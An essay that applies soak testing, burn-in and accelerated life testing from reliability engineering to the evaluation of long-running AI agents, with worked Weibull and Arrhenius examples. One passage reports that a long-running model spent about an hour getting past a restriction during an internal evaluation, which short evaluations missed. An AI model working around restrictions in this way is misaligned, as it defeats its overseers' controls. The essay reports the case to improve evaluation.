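# Soak Testing, Burn-in and Accelerated Life Testing as Precedents for Long-Horizon AI Evaluation

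## Testing for longer than anyone can wait

Reliability engineering is the study of how long products work, under what conditions, and why they fail. Much of the subject exists because products are meant to last longer than manufacturers can wait to test them. A lamp with a design life of 25,000 hours would take almost three years of continuous use to reach it, but manufacturers decide whether to sell the lamp after weeks or months of testing. They therefore have to infer from those short tests how it will perform over years.

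Developers of AI agents have recently run into the same problem. An agent is roughly a language model that acts on its own over many steps, for instance by writing and running code. Some agents now work for days or weeks, but many of the tests that inform a decision to release them finish in minutes or hours.

The simplest engineering response is to run the system for a long time anyway. A soak test, or endurance run, keeps a system under ordinary or heavy load long enough for slow failures to build up. For example, a home router might work perfectly when new but freeze every three weeks because its software fails to release a little memory each time a phone connects. A ten-minute test would miss this fault, so engineers would need to run a soak test for a month to catch it.

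In burn-in, by contrast, the manufacturer runs every unit for a while before delivery so that the weak ones fail in the factory rather than in somebody's house. A maker of computer power supplies might run each new unit at full load overnight and scrap the ones that die, since a badly soldered joint often gives out early. This improves the batch that leaves the factory, but the maker still doesn't know how many years the survivors will last.

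An accelerated life test does aim to estimate a lifetime in years. The tester raises a condition such as heat, voltage or humidity above its normal level so that failures come sooner, then uses a model to convert the result into a lifetime under normal conditions. The lamp maker can run lamps in a hot chamber, record how quickly they dim, and calculate how long they would have taken to dim in a living room. The calculation needs an acceleration factor, the number of ordinary hours equivalent to one hour in the chamber, and any error in that factor carries over into the estimated lifetime.

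### Survival and hazard

An exact account of these methods needs a way to describe how the risk of failure changes with age. Suppose a thousand identical-looking units start running together. The survival curve S(t) gives the probability that a unit has not failed by time t, so if 900 of them are still running after a week, S(one week) is about 0.9. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance, per unit of time, that a unit still running at time t will fail in the next short interval. Few people die at 105 because few reach that age, but the hazard at 105 is very high because those who do reach it are likely to die soon.

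Adding up the hazard from the start to time t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), which is the area under the hazard curve. In a short interval dt the group loses a fraction h(t)dt of whoever is left, so dS = −h(t)S(t)dt, and the solution of that equation is

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

When H is small, it nearly equals the fraction that has failed, so an H of 0.01 means that about 1% have failed. At H = 1, about 63% have failed.

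The simplest case is a constant hazard λ, which gives the exponential curve S(t) = exp(−λt). A unit that has survived a thousand hours is then exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. The tester can therefore run many short tests instead of one long one, because a thousand units running for one hour each give the same information about λ as one unit running for a thousand hours and replaced whenever it fails.

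Most things that wear out do not behave like that, and engineers often describe them with the Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s is the scale, the time by which 63% of units have failed, and k is the shape. The hazard at age t is (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1). It falls with age when k is below 1, as happens when a batch contains some weak units that fail early. It is constant when k = 1, which gives the exponential curve again, and rises when k is above 1, as in ordinary wear. Doubling a unit's age doubles its hazard if k = 2 and cuts it by about 30% if k = 0.5.

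This can matter more for a short test than people expect. Imagine three products that differ only in k, each with 99% of units surviving a one-hour test.

| Time running | k = 0.5 (falling hazard) | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 2 (rising hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 hours | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 day | 95% | 79% | 0.3% |
| 1 week | 88% | 18% | practically 0 |

Every column has the same one-hour pass rate, 99%, but a product with that rate could nearly always last the week or never last it. The scale s that fits this rate is about 9,900 hours in the first column, 100 in the second and 10 in the third.

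In principle, the tester could find k from the one-hour test itself by looking at when the failures happened. About ten of a thousand units fail within the hour. Of those ten, about seven should fail in the first half hour if k = 0.5, five if k = 1, and two or three if k = 2. Ten failures are too few to tell k = 0.5 from k = 1 with any confidence, though a much larger test would be enough. But even a larger test would not help with the router, because a leak that takes three weeks to fill the memory causes no failures in the first hour, however many routers are tested. A value of k fitted to the first hour would describe failures with other causes.

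### What an agent carries along with it

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. For long runs, the loop in which the agent operates matters as much as its tools. A program sends the model text, and the model produces more text, which may include a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or something else stops the loop. Some agents also have a memory store, which holds notes they can add to and read later.

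A model's context is the text available to it at a given step. It includes the instructions, the user's request and a record of the agent's earlier steps, including its mistakes. The context grows during a run but has a maximum size. Long runs therefore often depend on compaction, in which the system replaces a long context with a summary. The agent loses any information the summary omits unless it saved that information elsewhere.

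An agent at step 5,000 is in a different situation from the same agent at step 5, even though the model usually hasn't changed. OpenAI saw one effect of this in an internal model built to work for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them specifically on this helped.

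Clock time is also a doubtful measure of an agent's age. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) use the standard definition of reliability, the probability that a system performs its intended functions under expected conditions. They point out that the right time scale depends on the system, such as miles for an automated car or the number of calls for an algorithm. For agents, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) suggest task-hours or tool calls in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They add that operators rarely record either, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the number of failures.

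*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) reports one developer's log of a night in which coding agents built eleven features of a phone app over 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time, a little under four hours. After some changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features, so an hour of running on the second night was not the same amount of exposure as an hour on the first.

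### How long agents run, and how long the tests are

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The main change was in the longest turns, where Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. These figures come from interactive sessions with a person close by and are nearly a year old, so they are a poor guide to the longest runs of late 2026. They also don't form a survival curve, because a turn that ends when the work is done has not failed.

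In July 2026, OpenAI described models whose actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. The best-documented long project is probably the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, working largely autonomously with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state. The effort succeeded after the researchers moved the agents to a platform that kept a map of all the theorem statements outside any single agent's context.

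Some of the larger figures for agent work combine many separate runs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that users at the 99th percentile inside the company regularly generate more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. Since a day has only 24 hours, this total must include agents running in parallel, and it doesn't show how long any one of them ran. A long project may also consist of many short runs. Blahunka's overnight job started a fresh agent for each feature. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 agents that produced a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. If failures come from what accumulates in a context, 2,000 sessions that each start clean are very different from one session 2,000 times as long. The software engineer Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, makes a related distinction between a model's ability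 to see a long task through and a process that runs for hours or days, perhaps calling the model thousands of times.

On the evaluation side, the best-known number is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimates from a suite of mostly software tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. People often misread it as the time an agent can work alone, an error METR (2026) has corrected. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes of human labour (95% confidence interval 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours). Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent that works four times as fast would finish an eight-hour task in two hours.

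The runs are therefore fairly short. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent makes six independent attempts at each task, up to a limit on time and on tokens (the units of text that a model processes). All of the roughly one thousand runs should in theory finish in about a day, so no single run can be much longer than that. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that would take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, METR warned in May that measurements above 16 human hours were unreliable with that suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

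Other published evaluations are about as long or shorter. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, OpenAI reports roughly 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, both from simulations of running time. The Fermat project lasted about 400 times as long as a 40-minute task.

The gap seems to have done harm in at least one case. OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to its long-running model and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one episode, during an internal evaluation, the model took about an hour to get past a restriction at which earlier models had given up. An evaluation with a half-hour limit would have missed this. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and concluded that an evaluation should match the length of real runs as well as their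 content. That is good advice, but for a run of several weeks it means a soak test that also takes several weeks.

Suppose a laboratory's only evidence is a thousand one-hour runs, none of which failed. The standard calculation puts the cumulative hazard over the first hour below 0.003, with 95% confidence. If the hazard is constant, a one-week run then has at least a 60% chance of finishing without failure. That lower bound rises to 96% if k = 0.5 and falls to practically zero if k = 2. Better statistics on the first hour would not close this range, because it comes almost entirely from what the laboratory assumes about how the hazard changes over the other 167 hours.

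Pan and colleagues think that established reliability methods, including accelerated testing, apply to AI systems once engineers reinterpret stress, repair and exposure. They may well be right, but lamp makers have a model that relates hours of testing at high temperature to hours of ordinary use, and nobody yet has one for a language-model agent. This leaves open whether a short test can support any numerical estimate for a long run, and what would have to be true of the agent, the test and the failures for that estimate to hold.

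## How stress is converted into time

A few weeks in a hot chamber can stand in for years in a living room only if heat makes a lamp age faster without changing how it ages. Engineers express this condition through the survival curve. Suppose that stress speeds up one failure mechanism, the process that produces a failure, by an acceleration factor AF. Then

S_stress(t) = S_use(AF × t).

If AF is 20, the share of lamps still working after 100 hours in the chamber equals the share still working after 2,000 hours at use conditions, the normal conditions the tester wants to know about. The same factor has to hold at every age, so 500 hours in the chamber must match 10,000 at use conditions. Statisticians call this the accelerated-failure-time property. It is a strong assumption. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) points out that stress could also speed up one part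 of a product's life more than another, in which case no single number would convert the hours.

On a logarithmic time axis, dividing every failure time by 20 moves each point left by the same distance, so the stressed curve is the ordinary curve shifted to the left. For a Weibull curve, the scale s shrinks to s/AF and the shape k stays the same, so the tester can check whether k matches across stress levels. If k is about 2 at one raised temperature and 0.8 at another, no single factor converts one set of failure times into the other, and the units are probably failing for different reasons. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, recommends plotting the results from all the stress levels together to see whether the lines are roughly parallel.

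The hazard rate can rise by a factor greater than AF. With a constant hazard, an AF of 20 makes a stressed unit 20 times as likely to fail in the next hour as an unstressed one. With k = 2, the same AF makes it 400 times as likely to fail at the same clock time, because it is ageing 20 times as fast and is already 20 times as old.

### Running a product more often

The simplest way to shorten a test is to keep the stress the same and cut the idle time between uses. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years in a household that does 8 loads a week. On a test bench that does 112 loads a week, 14 times the household rate, the median life drops to about 10 months. In both cases, the median is roughly 5,000 loads.

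When a test speeds up use, the acceleration factor (AF) is the test rate divided by the normal rate. ReliaSoft's *Introduction to Accelerated Life Testing* gives the example of a washer used six hours a week, which a tester could run around the clock for a 28-fold gain. The calculation is right only if the number of cycles to failure doesn't depend on how quickly the cycles come, a condition engineers call reciprocity. A toaster under test, for instance, has to cool down between cycles because leftover heat would add to the damage. The error can also go the other way, because some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster. When reciprocity doesn't hold, engineers often use AF = (test rate / normal rate)^p and estimate p from tests at two or more rates.

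None of this helps with a server that already runs all day. It is less clear whether this helps with coding agents, which may spend much of a night waiting.

### Heat and the Arrhenius relation

For a product without idle time, the tester has to raise a stressor, a condition that makes failures come sooner at higher levels. In electronics this is often temperature, because many faults come from slow chemical reactions or from atoms migrating through solid material. In both cases the atoms have to get over an energy barrier, and at any moment only a tiny fraction of them have enough thermal energy to do so. Warming the material increases that fraction steeply. The chemist Svante Arrhenius found the pattern by observation in the late 1800s:

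rate = A exp(−Ea / (k_B T)).

T is the temperature in kelvin, k_B is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin, and no relation to the Weibull k), and A is a constant of the material. Ea is the activation energy, roughly the height of the barrier. If a unit fails once the reaction has done a fixed amount of damage, doubling the rate halves the time to failure. The acceleration factor is therefore the rate under stress divided by the rate in use, and A cancels:

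AF = exp[(Ea / k_B)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)].

The chip industry commonly tests parts for 1,000 hours at 125 °C to estimate their reliability in use at 55 °C. In kelvin these temperatures are 398.15 and 328.15, and the formula reduces to AF = exp(6.22 × Ea), with Ea in electronvolts (eV). An activation energy of 0.7 eV gives a factor of about 78. *Details of Reliability Calculations*, which describes the chip maker Analog Devices' own method, gives 77 for the same temperatures and energy.

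| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | What 1,000 test hours stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.9 eV | 270 | 31 years |

All three rows describe the same parts in the same oven for the same six weeks, so the twelvefold difference comes entirely from Ea. A tester can't choose Ea without knowing what is going wrong inside the part. *Calculation of Semiconductor Failure Rates*, Vigrass's guide to practice at the chip maker Intersil, gives 0.3 to 0.5 eV for defects in a chip's oxide layers, 0.45 for corrosion, 1.0 for contamination and up to 1.3 for other mechanisms. JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, has published a longer list for engineers who only have data from stress tests. A laboratory would need similar lists for the ways agents fail to convert an hour of heavy load on an agent into days of ordinary work.

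One test can need a different acceleration factor for each failure mechanism. In Vigrass's worked example, 600 chips run for 3,000 hours at 150 °C and two fail, one from a flaw in the photoresist (the light-sensitive coating used to pattern chips) and the other from an oxide defect. The activation energies are 0.7 eV for photoresist flaws and 0.3 eV for oxide defects, so an hour of the test equals 148 hours at 55 °C for the former but only 8.5 hours for the latter. The test's 1.8 million device-hours are therefore equivalent to about 266 million hours for photoresist flaws and 15 million for oxide defects.

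Vigrass also gives default values for when the activation energy is unknown: 0.7 eV for a failure with an unknown mechanism and 1.0 eV for a test with no failures. Under the 125 °C test, 1.0 eV gives an acceleration factor of about 500, so 1,000 hours without a failure would count as 57 years. The 1.0 eV value is set by convention rather than measured, and it is generous because a test without failures doesn't show which mechanism will eventually matter.

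Even a measured Ea is usually an approximation, because most failures involve several chemical steps, each with its own activation energy. Escobar and Meeker explain that engineers hope one slow step controls the rate of the whole process, so that a single "quasi-activation energy" can describe it, but that they can rarely verify this completely.

### A test from start to finish

The tester first chooses a failure mechanism to study and a stressor that drives it. Heat would be a good choice for corrosion inside a chip but probably a poor one for a hinge that snaps after too many openings.

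The engineer must next decide how far to raise the stress. Fitting a relation between stress and life requires at least two stress levels, and a third lets the engineer check the relation's form. The highest level must not cause failures that would never happen in ordinary use, and the lowest must still produce some failures in the time available. Putting more units at the lower levels also helps, because a smaller share will fail there. The engineer can try out plans on simulated data beforehand. *A General Simulation-Based Optimisation Framework for Multipoint Constant-Stress Accelerated Life Tests* (2025) sets out a systematic way to do this, with the aim of predicting the median life at the design stress as well as possible.

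NIST works through a test of an electronic component that normally operates at 25 °C. The test runs for 1,000 hours and is used to estimate how many components will fail within 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

| Temperature | Components | Failures | Fitted median life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 °C | 100 | 5 | 3,500 hours |
| 105 °C | 50 | 35 | 610 hours |
| 125 °C | 25 | 24 | 200 hours |

After the run, engineers examine the failed components to confirm that they all failed by the same mechanism. If one failed for another reason, they treat it as having survived the mechanism of interest up to that moment. They also include components still working at 1,000 hours in the analysis, recording their lifetimes as more than 1,000 hours.

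The analyst then fits a life distribution at each temperature. NIST uses the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve. The width of that curve, sigma, plays the same role as the Weibull k and should be the same at every temperature. The three estimates, 0.91, 0.66 and 0.81, are close enough given how few components failed at 85 °C.

These fits give the median lifetimes in the last column. Under the Arrhenius relation, the logarithm of the median should rise linearly with 1/T, and the slope gives the activation energy, here 0.81 eV. Extending the line to 25 °C gives a median lifetime of about 507,000 hours, or 58 years, which is roughly 2,700 times the median at 125 °C. NIST prints 3,708 for this factor, but its own fitted values give about 2,700. With an average sigma of 0.74, about 1.4% of components should fail within 100,000 hours at 25 °C.

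NIST then analyses the same data by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed results most probable. The activation energy changes only from 0.81 to 0.86 eV, but the projected share of failures drops from 1.4% to 0.3%. The two methods agree closely at 105 and 125 °C. They differ most at 85 °C, the test temperature closest to ordinary use. Only five failures were available to fit the curve there, and the fitted median is 3,500 hours by one method and about 7,300 by the other.

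A projection like this needs an interval around it. NIST's standard error for the activation energy, 0.076 eV, implies a 95% interval of about 0.71 to 1.01 eV, which puts the acceleration factor between 125 °C and 25 °C at about 1,100 to 20,000. This range covers only the random error from testing a limited number of components, and it is valid only if the straight line continues to 25 °C, 60 degrees below the coldest test.

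Engineers disagree about how large an acceleration factor is credible. Escobar and Meeker quote a 1991 comment by Evans that factors of 10 are not unreasonable but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination". NIST, however, describes routine chip tests that use factors of several hundred to several thousand, known from earlier testing. These tests are for electromigration, in which a current gradually moves the metal atoms in a chip's wiring. A large factor is easier to defend for a mechanism with a long test history, like this one, than for one that nobody has studied.

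Some testers extrapolate less by including units at use conditions. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of an electronic device for use at 10 °C. None of 30 units failed at that temperature, compared with 10 of 100 at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. The 30 units at 10 °C couldn't show how long the device lasts, but they would have revealed a mechanism that made many units fail early even without added heat.

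### Voltage, combined stresses and thermal cycling

For stressors such as voltage, pressure and mechanical load, engineers usually replace the Arrhenius formula with an inverse power law, in which life is proportional to 1/Vⁿ. The acceleration factor is then

AF = (V_stress / V_use)ⁿ.

Escobar and Meeker apply the inverse power law to a new mica-based insulation for electrical generators, with a design level of 120 volts per millimetre. Engineers tested 15 samples at each of five levels from 170 to 220 volts per millimetre. After 6,480 hours, or about nine months, 36 of the 75 samples had failed, though none at the lowest level. The estimated exponent n was 9, which makes the acceleration factor at 170 volts per millimetre about 23. Nine months at that level would then represent 17 years at the design level. As with activation energy, a modest error in the exponent changes the factor greatly.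 It is 11 if n = 7 and 46 if n = 11.

The exponent of 9 has a simple physical interpretation. Insulation loses strength with age and fails when its strength falls below the applied voltage. If strength declines in proportion to t^(−1/9), doubling the insulation's age reduces its strength by only about 7%. Because the decline is so gradual, insulation under a slightly higher voltage fails much sooner. Escobar and Meeker call this only a motivation for the law, since nobody has derived the law from molecular behavior. Engineers rely on it mainly because it has described many materials well.

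The Eyring relation handles several stresses at once. It comes from Henry Eyring's theory of reaction rates, which also explains why the Arrhenius formula works as well as it does. For temperature and one other stress X, the rate is

rate = A Tᵐ exp(−Ea / (k_B T)) exp(BX + CX / (k_B T)).

The factor Tᵐ usually makes little difference, and engineers often drop it. The term with C lets the effect of heat depend on the level of the other stress. If C is zero, the tester can calculate a factor for each stress separately and multiply them, so a factor of 10 from heat and 4 from voltage gives 40. Setting X to the logarithm of the voltage turns the second part into the inverse power law. *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (2026) uses this combination, with life proportional to e^(b/T) U^(−n), where T is temperature and U is the second stress.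 The usual model of electromigration has the same form, with current density as the second stress and n around 2, so doubling the current density at a fixed temperature cuts life to about a quarter.

Combining stresses gives a tester a large total acceleration factor without pushing any one stress very high, but it requires a bigger experiment. For a part that normally runs at 4 volts and 25 °C, NIST suggests testing at 12 volts at 85, 105 and 125 °C, and at 6 and 8 volts at 125 °C. The three tests at 12 volts measure the effect of heat, and the three at 125 °C measure the effect of voltage. No test combines a lower voltage with a lower temperature, so the plan can't separately estimate C, the interaction between heat and voltage. The engineer has to assume that heat has the same effect at 4 volts as at 12.

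Changes in temperature can also cause damage. When a circuit warms up and cools down, its materials expand and contract by different amounts, and the repeated strain eventually cracks a solder joint. Under the Coffin-Manson relation, the number of cycles to failure is proportional to 1/(ΔT)^β, where ΔT is the temperature swing in each cycle. Escobar and Meeker cite values of β of about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic around integrated circuits.

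Suppose a device warms by 30 °C once a day and a test chamber puts it through swings of 120 °C. Each test cycle does the damage of 16 ordinary ones if β = 2, as for the metal joint, and of about 1,000 if β = 5. If the chamber also runs 24 cycles a day, the overall factor for the metal joint is about 130. This is less than 16 × 24 = 384 because joints typically survive more cycles when the cycles come faster. NIST's version of the relation accounts for this with a frequency term, and with its typical exponent of one third, the joint lasts for about 2.9 times as many cycles at the higher rate. This estimate omits a further term for the peak temperature in each cycle.

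### Measuring decline instead of waiting for failure

All of these tests need failures, but a reliable product may produce hardly any even under stress. An accelerated degradation test instead tracks a measurable decline. The tester defines failure as a particular level of decline, takes readings during the test, and extends each unit's trend until it reaches that level.

In an example from NIST, a component fails when one of its parameters has changed by 30%. Engineers test five components at each of 65, 85 and 105 °C and measure the parameter at 200, 500 and 1,000 hours. In one component at 65 °C, it has changed by 2.81% after 1,000 hours and would reach 30% after about 10,700 hours at that rate. Only five of the fifteen components fail during the test, one at 85 °C and four at 105 °C. That is too few to fit an acceleration model to the failure times, but the 45 readings are enough and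 give an activation energy of 0.82 eV.

This makes tests at mild stress worthwhile. None of the components at 65 °C failed, so an ordinary life test would have yielded very little information from them, but each still provided three readings from conditions relatively close to normal use.

LED makers routinely estimate lifetime from dimming because a good LED dims long before it goes dark. In a test that Escobar and Meeker describe, a unit counted as failed when its light output fell to 60% of the starting value. The test used six temperatures and two current levels, and no unit had failed by the end. The engineers still projected a failure time for each unit, after plotting output against the square root of time to straighten the trends. LM-80, the industry's standard test for LED packages, also tracks degradation at constant raised stress. *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven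 Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization for LED Lighting Systems* (2026) fits an Arrhenius model to such data, assuming that the failure mechanism is the same at every stress level. Because a plain acceleration factor gives only a single best estimate, the paper adds a Bayesian analysis to show how uncertain the projection is.

The method depends on finding a quantity that declines in a regular way and reaches a known value when the product fails. Many failure mechanisms have no such quantity. Some units also recover partway through a test, and measurement error can hide a slow trend. NIST therefore advises running at least one group at a stress high enough to cause real failures, then checking whether they happen at the times predicted from the trends.

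## When a stress test does not predict normal life

In 1972, AT&T had a radically new design for a lead-acid battery. Based on an accelerated test, engineers expected the battery to last 70 years. Hundreds of thousands went into service during the 1970s, but problems started in 1978, and a large proportion needed replacing. *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences* (Meeker, 2016) lists this among several reliability disasters, along with a refrigerator compressor that General Electric developed between 1983 and 1986.

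GE stopped its accelerated test of the compressor after a year without failures. By 1987, more than a million compressors were in service. The first one failed after a year and a half, and nearly all of them would have failed early, so GE replaced every one it could find, at a cost of more than $450 million. If nearly every unit is going to fail early, a year under raised stress should produce some failures, unless the stress does little to speed up the mechanism responsible.

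*Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (Meeker and Escobar, 1998) gave engineers a general warning about the extrapolation these tests depend on. In 2013, Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos followed it with a list of specific mistakes, some of them statistical, such as putting the same number of units at every stress level. The more serious mistakes happen because the tester doesn't know which mechanism the stress is speeding up, or by how much.

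### Two mechanisms in one oven

In the 125 °C chip test described earlier, a thousand hours are equivalent to 8.9 years at 55 °C if the activation energy is 0.7 eV. If the same chip can also fail by a second mechanism with an activation energy of 0.3 eV, the acceleration factor for that mechanism is only about 6.5, so the same thousand hours are equivalent to nearly nine months at 55 °C.

The second mechanism may also matter most in normal use. In the following invented case, each median is the life the chip would have if only that mechanism were at work.

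| | Mechanism A (0.7 eV) | Mechanism B (0.3 eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Median life at 55 °C | 20 years | 5 years |
| Acceleration factor at 125 °C | 78 | 6.5 |
| Median life at 125 °C | 2,300 hours | 6,800 hours |

Mechanism B usually causes failure first in normal use, but mechanism A usually does in the oven, so engineers call B a masked failure mode. If both mechanisms have a Weibull shape parameter (k) of 2, B causes about 94% of failures at 55 °C and only 10% at 125 °C. A tester who attributed every failure to A would predict a median life of 19 years, when the true figure is just under five.

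Testing at several high temperatures would not reveal the error. Mechanism A causes most of the failures at any temperature above about 91 °C, so ovens at 105, 125 and 145 °C would give parallel lines and a fitted activation energy of about 0.65 eV. Neither would look suspicious, and the predicted median would still be 14 years. An oven at 70 °C would expose the error, but it would take nearly three years for half the chips in it to fail. Escobar and Meeker note that test data can usually reveal only the most serious faults in an acceleration model, and are typically no help in finding faults close to use conditions.

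Examining the failed chips is better protection. If 20 chips have failed at 125 °C, about two should show signs of B, though there is about a one in eight chance that none will.

Mixing failure mechanisms can also hide how risk changes with age. Meeker gives field data on 30 units of an electronic device, 15 of which failed from surges and 7 from wear. A single Weibull curve fitted to all the failures has a k of 0.93, which suggests that an old unit is no more likely to fail than a new one. That conclusion is strange, because wear caused almost a third of the failures. Fitting a separate curve to each failure mode avoids this problem.

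### Stress that brings in a new mechanism

Both mechanisms in the masking example exist at 55 °C, but raised stress can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. In the LED test described earlier, a new failure mode appeared at the highest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps. The engineers at first kept those readings and added a term to their model to fit them better. The model then predicted a shorter life in normal use, at 20 °C and 20 milliamps, than under stress, which is physically impossible. They dropped the readings from the highest setting and refitted the model.

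A new failure mechanism at high stress often makes a product look better than it is, and that error is easier to believe than an absurd result. For example, if an insulating material's life is inversely proportional to the sixth power of the voltage stress, halving the stress multiplies its life by 64. Suppose a tester measures life at 200 and 100 kilovolts per millimetre to predict life at 50. If a new mechanism cuts life at 200 to a quarter, the tester will see a 256-fold difference between the two levels and expect the same gain from 100 to 50. The shorter life at 200 therefore makes the predicted life at 50 four times too long.

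Meeker gives a real example of this kind of test, on a laminated insulation for use at about 50 kilovolts per millimetre. The five test levels ran from about 100 to 361, and he refitted the model without the highest one. He warns that conclusions will be too optimistic if nobody recognises the new failure modes that appear at high stress.

Lithium-ion batteries age by different mechanisms at different temperatures. When a cell charges, lithium should move into the negative electrode, but in the cold some of it settles on the surface as metal, which engineers call plating. A film also grows on the electrode. Electrode measurements at different temperatures showed that plating is the main cause of aging below about 25 °C and film growth is the main cause above it. Heat speeds up film growth but not plating, so a hot test can't show how long a battery will last in a cold garage.

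Another experiment tested 32 lithium-ion pouch cells, eight at each of 10, 25, 45 and 60 °C. Engineers charged and discharged them repeatedly and measured their capacity every 50 cycles. At the three lower temperatures, the rate of capacity loss fell at first and then stayed fairly steady. The cells at 60 °C followed a similar pattern for about 250 cycles, after which their capacity fell sharply. They also began to differ widely from one another, perhaps because the mechanism of capacity loss changed at a different time in each cell, though capacity readings alone can't confirm that.

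The capacity losses at the four temperatures didn't fall on the straight line that the Arrhenius relation predicts. A line fitted to the points at 250 cycles still had an R² of 0.95, which many people would consider a good fit. By 400 cycles, R² had dropped to 0.89 and the activation energy had changed too.

The conversion factor can drift even without a sudden break. One company stored zinc button batteries at 23 °C and at 60 °C, and treated 20 days at 60 °C as equivalent to a year at 23 °C. Comparing the capacity lost in the first two years at 23 °C with the loss in the first 40 days at 60 °C gives an acceleration factor of 21. The same comparison for years three to five gives less than 16, so no single factor fitted the whole five-year record.

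### Extending the line too far

Even if the failure mechanism stays the same at every temperature, the tester must extrapolate beyond the data, and any error grows with the distance. Meeker describes a test meant to predict the life of a new integrated circuit at 100 °C. Fifty devices went into each of five ovens, at 150, 175, 200, 250 and 300 °C, but devices failed only at 250 and 300 °C. The tester therefore had to extrapolate to 150 °C below the lowest temperature at which any device failed. Over that distance, an error of 0.1 eV in the activation energy changes the predicted life by a factor of 2.4.

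The choice of formula for extrapolating from the test to normal use can matter even more. In a spring test that Escobar and Meeker discuss, engineers compressed springs by different distances for up to five million cycles to predict when 10% would fail under a much smaller compression. The prediction is 900 million cycles if the logarithm of life depends on the logarithm of the compression distance, but 84 million if it depends on the distance itself. The first formula fit the data better, but the data couldn't rule out the second. The engineers also preferred the first because of their experience with similar materials, though they could have designed for the shorter predicted life to be safe.

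A tester needs a physical model or evidence from experience to extrapolate from an accelerated test, even when there is no other way to get an answer in time. Escobar and Meeker cite a 1977 argument by Evans that a weak extrapolation is not justified just because the accelerated test is "the only game in town".

### Idle time and whole systems

A test that speeds up wear only by running a product more often avoids high temperatures and voltages, but it leaves out most of the product's idle time. After 10 months of testing, the washing-machine bearing described earlier has done 12 years of work. A rubber seal that slowly hardens with age is still only 10 months old, so a machine that passes this test could leak in its eighth year.

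Airbags are an extreme case, because an inflator may sit in a car for a decade before it has to work once. Doganaksoy, Meeker and Hahn (2021), in *Achieving Product Reliability*, discuss the Takata inflators that led to a 2015 recall of 28 million vehicles. Moisture could get into the canister over the years and make the propellant more explosive. Older inflators, and those in hot and humid regions, were up to ten times as likely to rupture. Test-firing any number of new inflators would not have reproduced this aging effect.

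Meeker and colleagues count testing a complete product under raised stress among the pitfalls, although it sounds more realistic than testing the parts separately. Each part has its own failure mechanisms and acceleration factors, so usually no single factor applies to the whole product. The most fragile part also limits how much stress the test can apply. Battery makers usually keep lithium-ion cells at or below 60 °C in tests because the electrolyte becomes unstable above that, so the chips in a laptop tested with its battery inside can't be heated to 125 °C. For a chip that normally runs at 55 °C, testing at 60 °C speeds up a 0.7 eV mechanism by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with 78 at 125 °C.

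The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on testing American defence systems, recommends accelerated life tests mainly where one failure mode dominates and depends on a single type of stress. That usually means testing components. A tester can still speed up the test of a whole system by using the system more often under normal conditions, provided idle time does little damage.

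### Finding weak points without predicting a lifetime

Despite its name, a highly accelerated life test, or HALT, is not meant to predict lifetimes. Engineers take a few prototypes and raise the temperature and vibration until something breaks. They apply the stresses separately and together, and often add rapid swings between hot and cold. They usually leave out humidity because its effects take too long to appear. When a part fails, they find out why and decide whether to redesign it.

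Suppose a circuit board loses a connector on the second day of a stress test, at 110 °C and under heavy vibration. The engineers have learned that the connector is a weak point. To convert those two days into years of normal use, they would need an acceleration factor for that connector under that combination of heat and vibration, which also changed during the test. Nobody is likely to have one. And once the engineers replace the connector, the product they sell will differ from the one they tested. Escobar and Meeker therefore consider it very risky, at the least, to predict normal life from a test like this.

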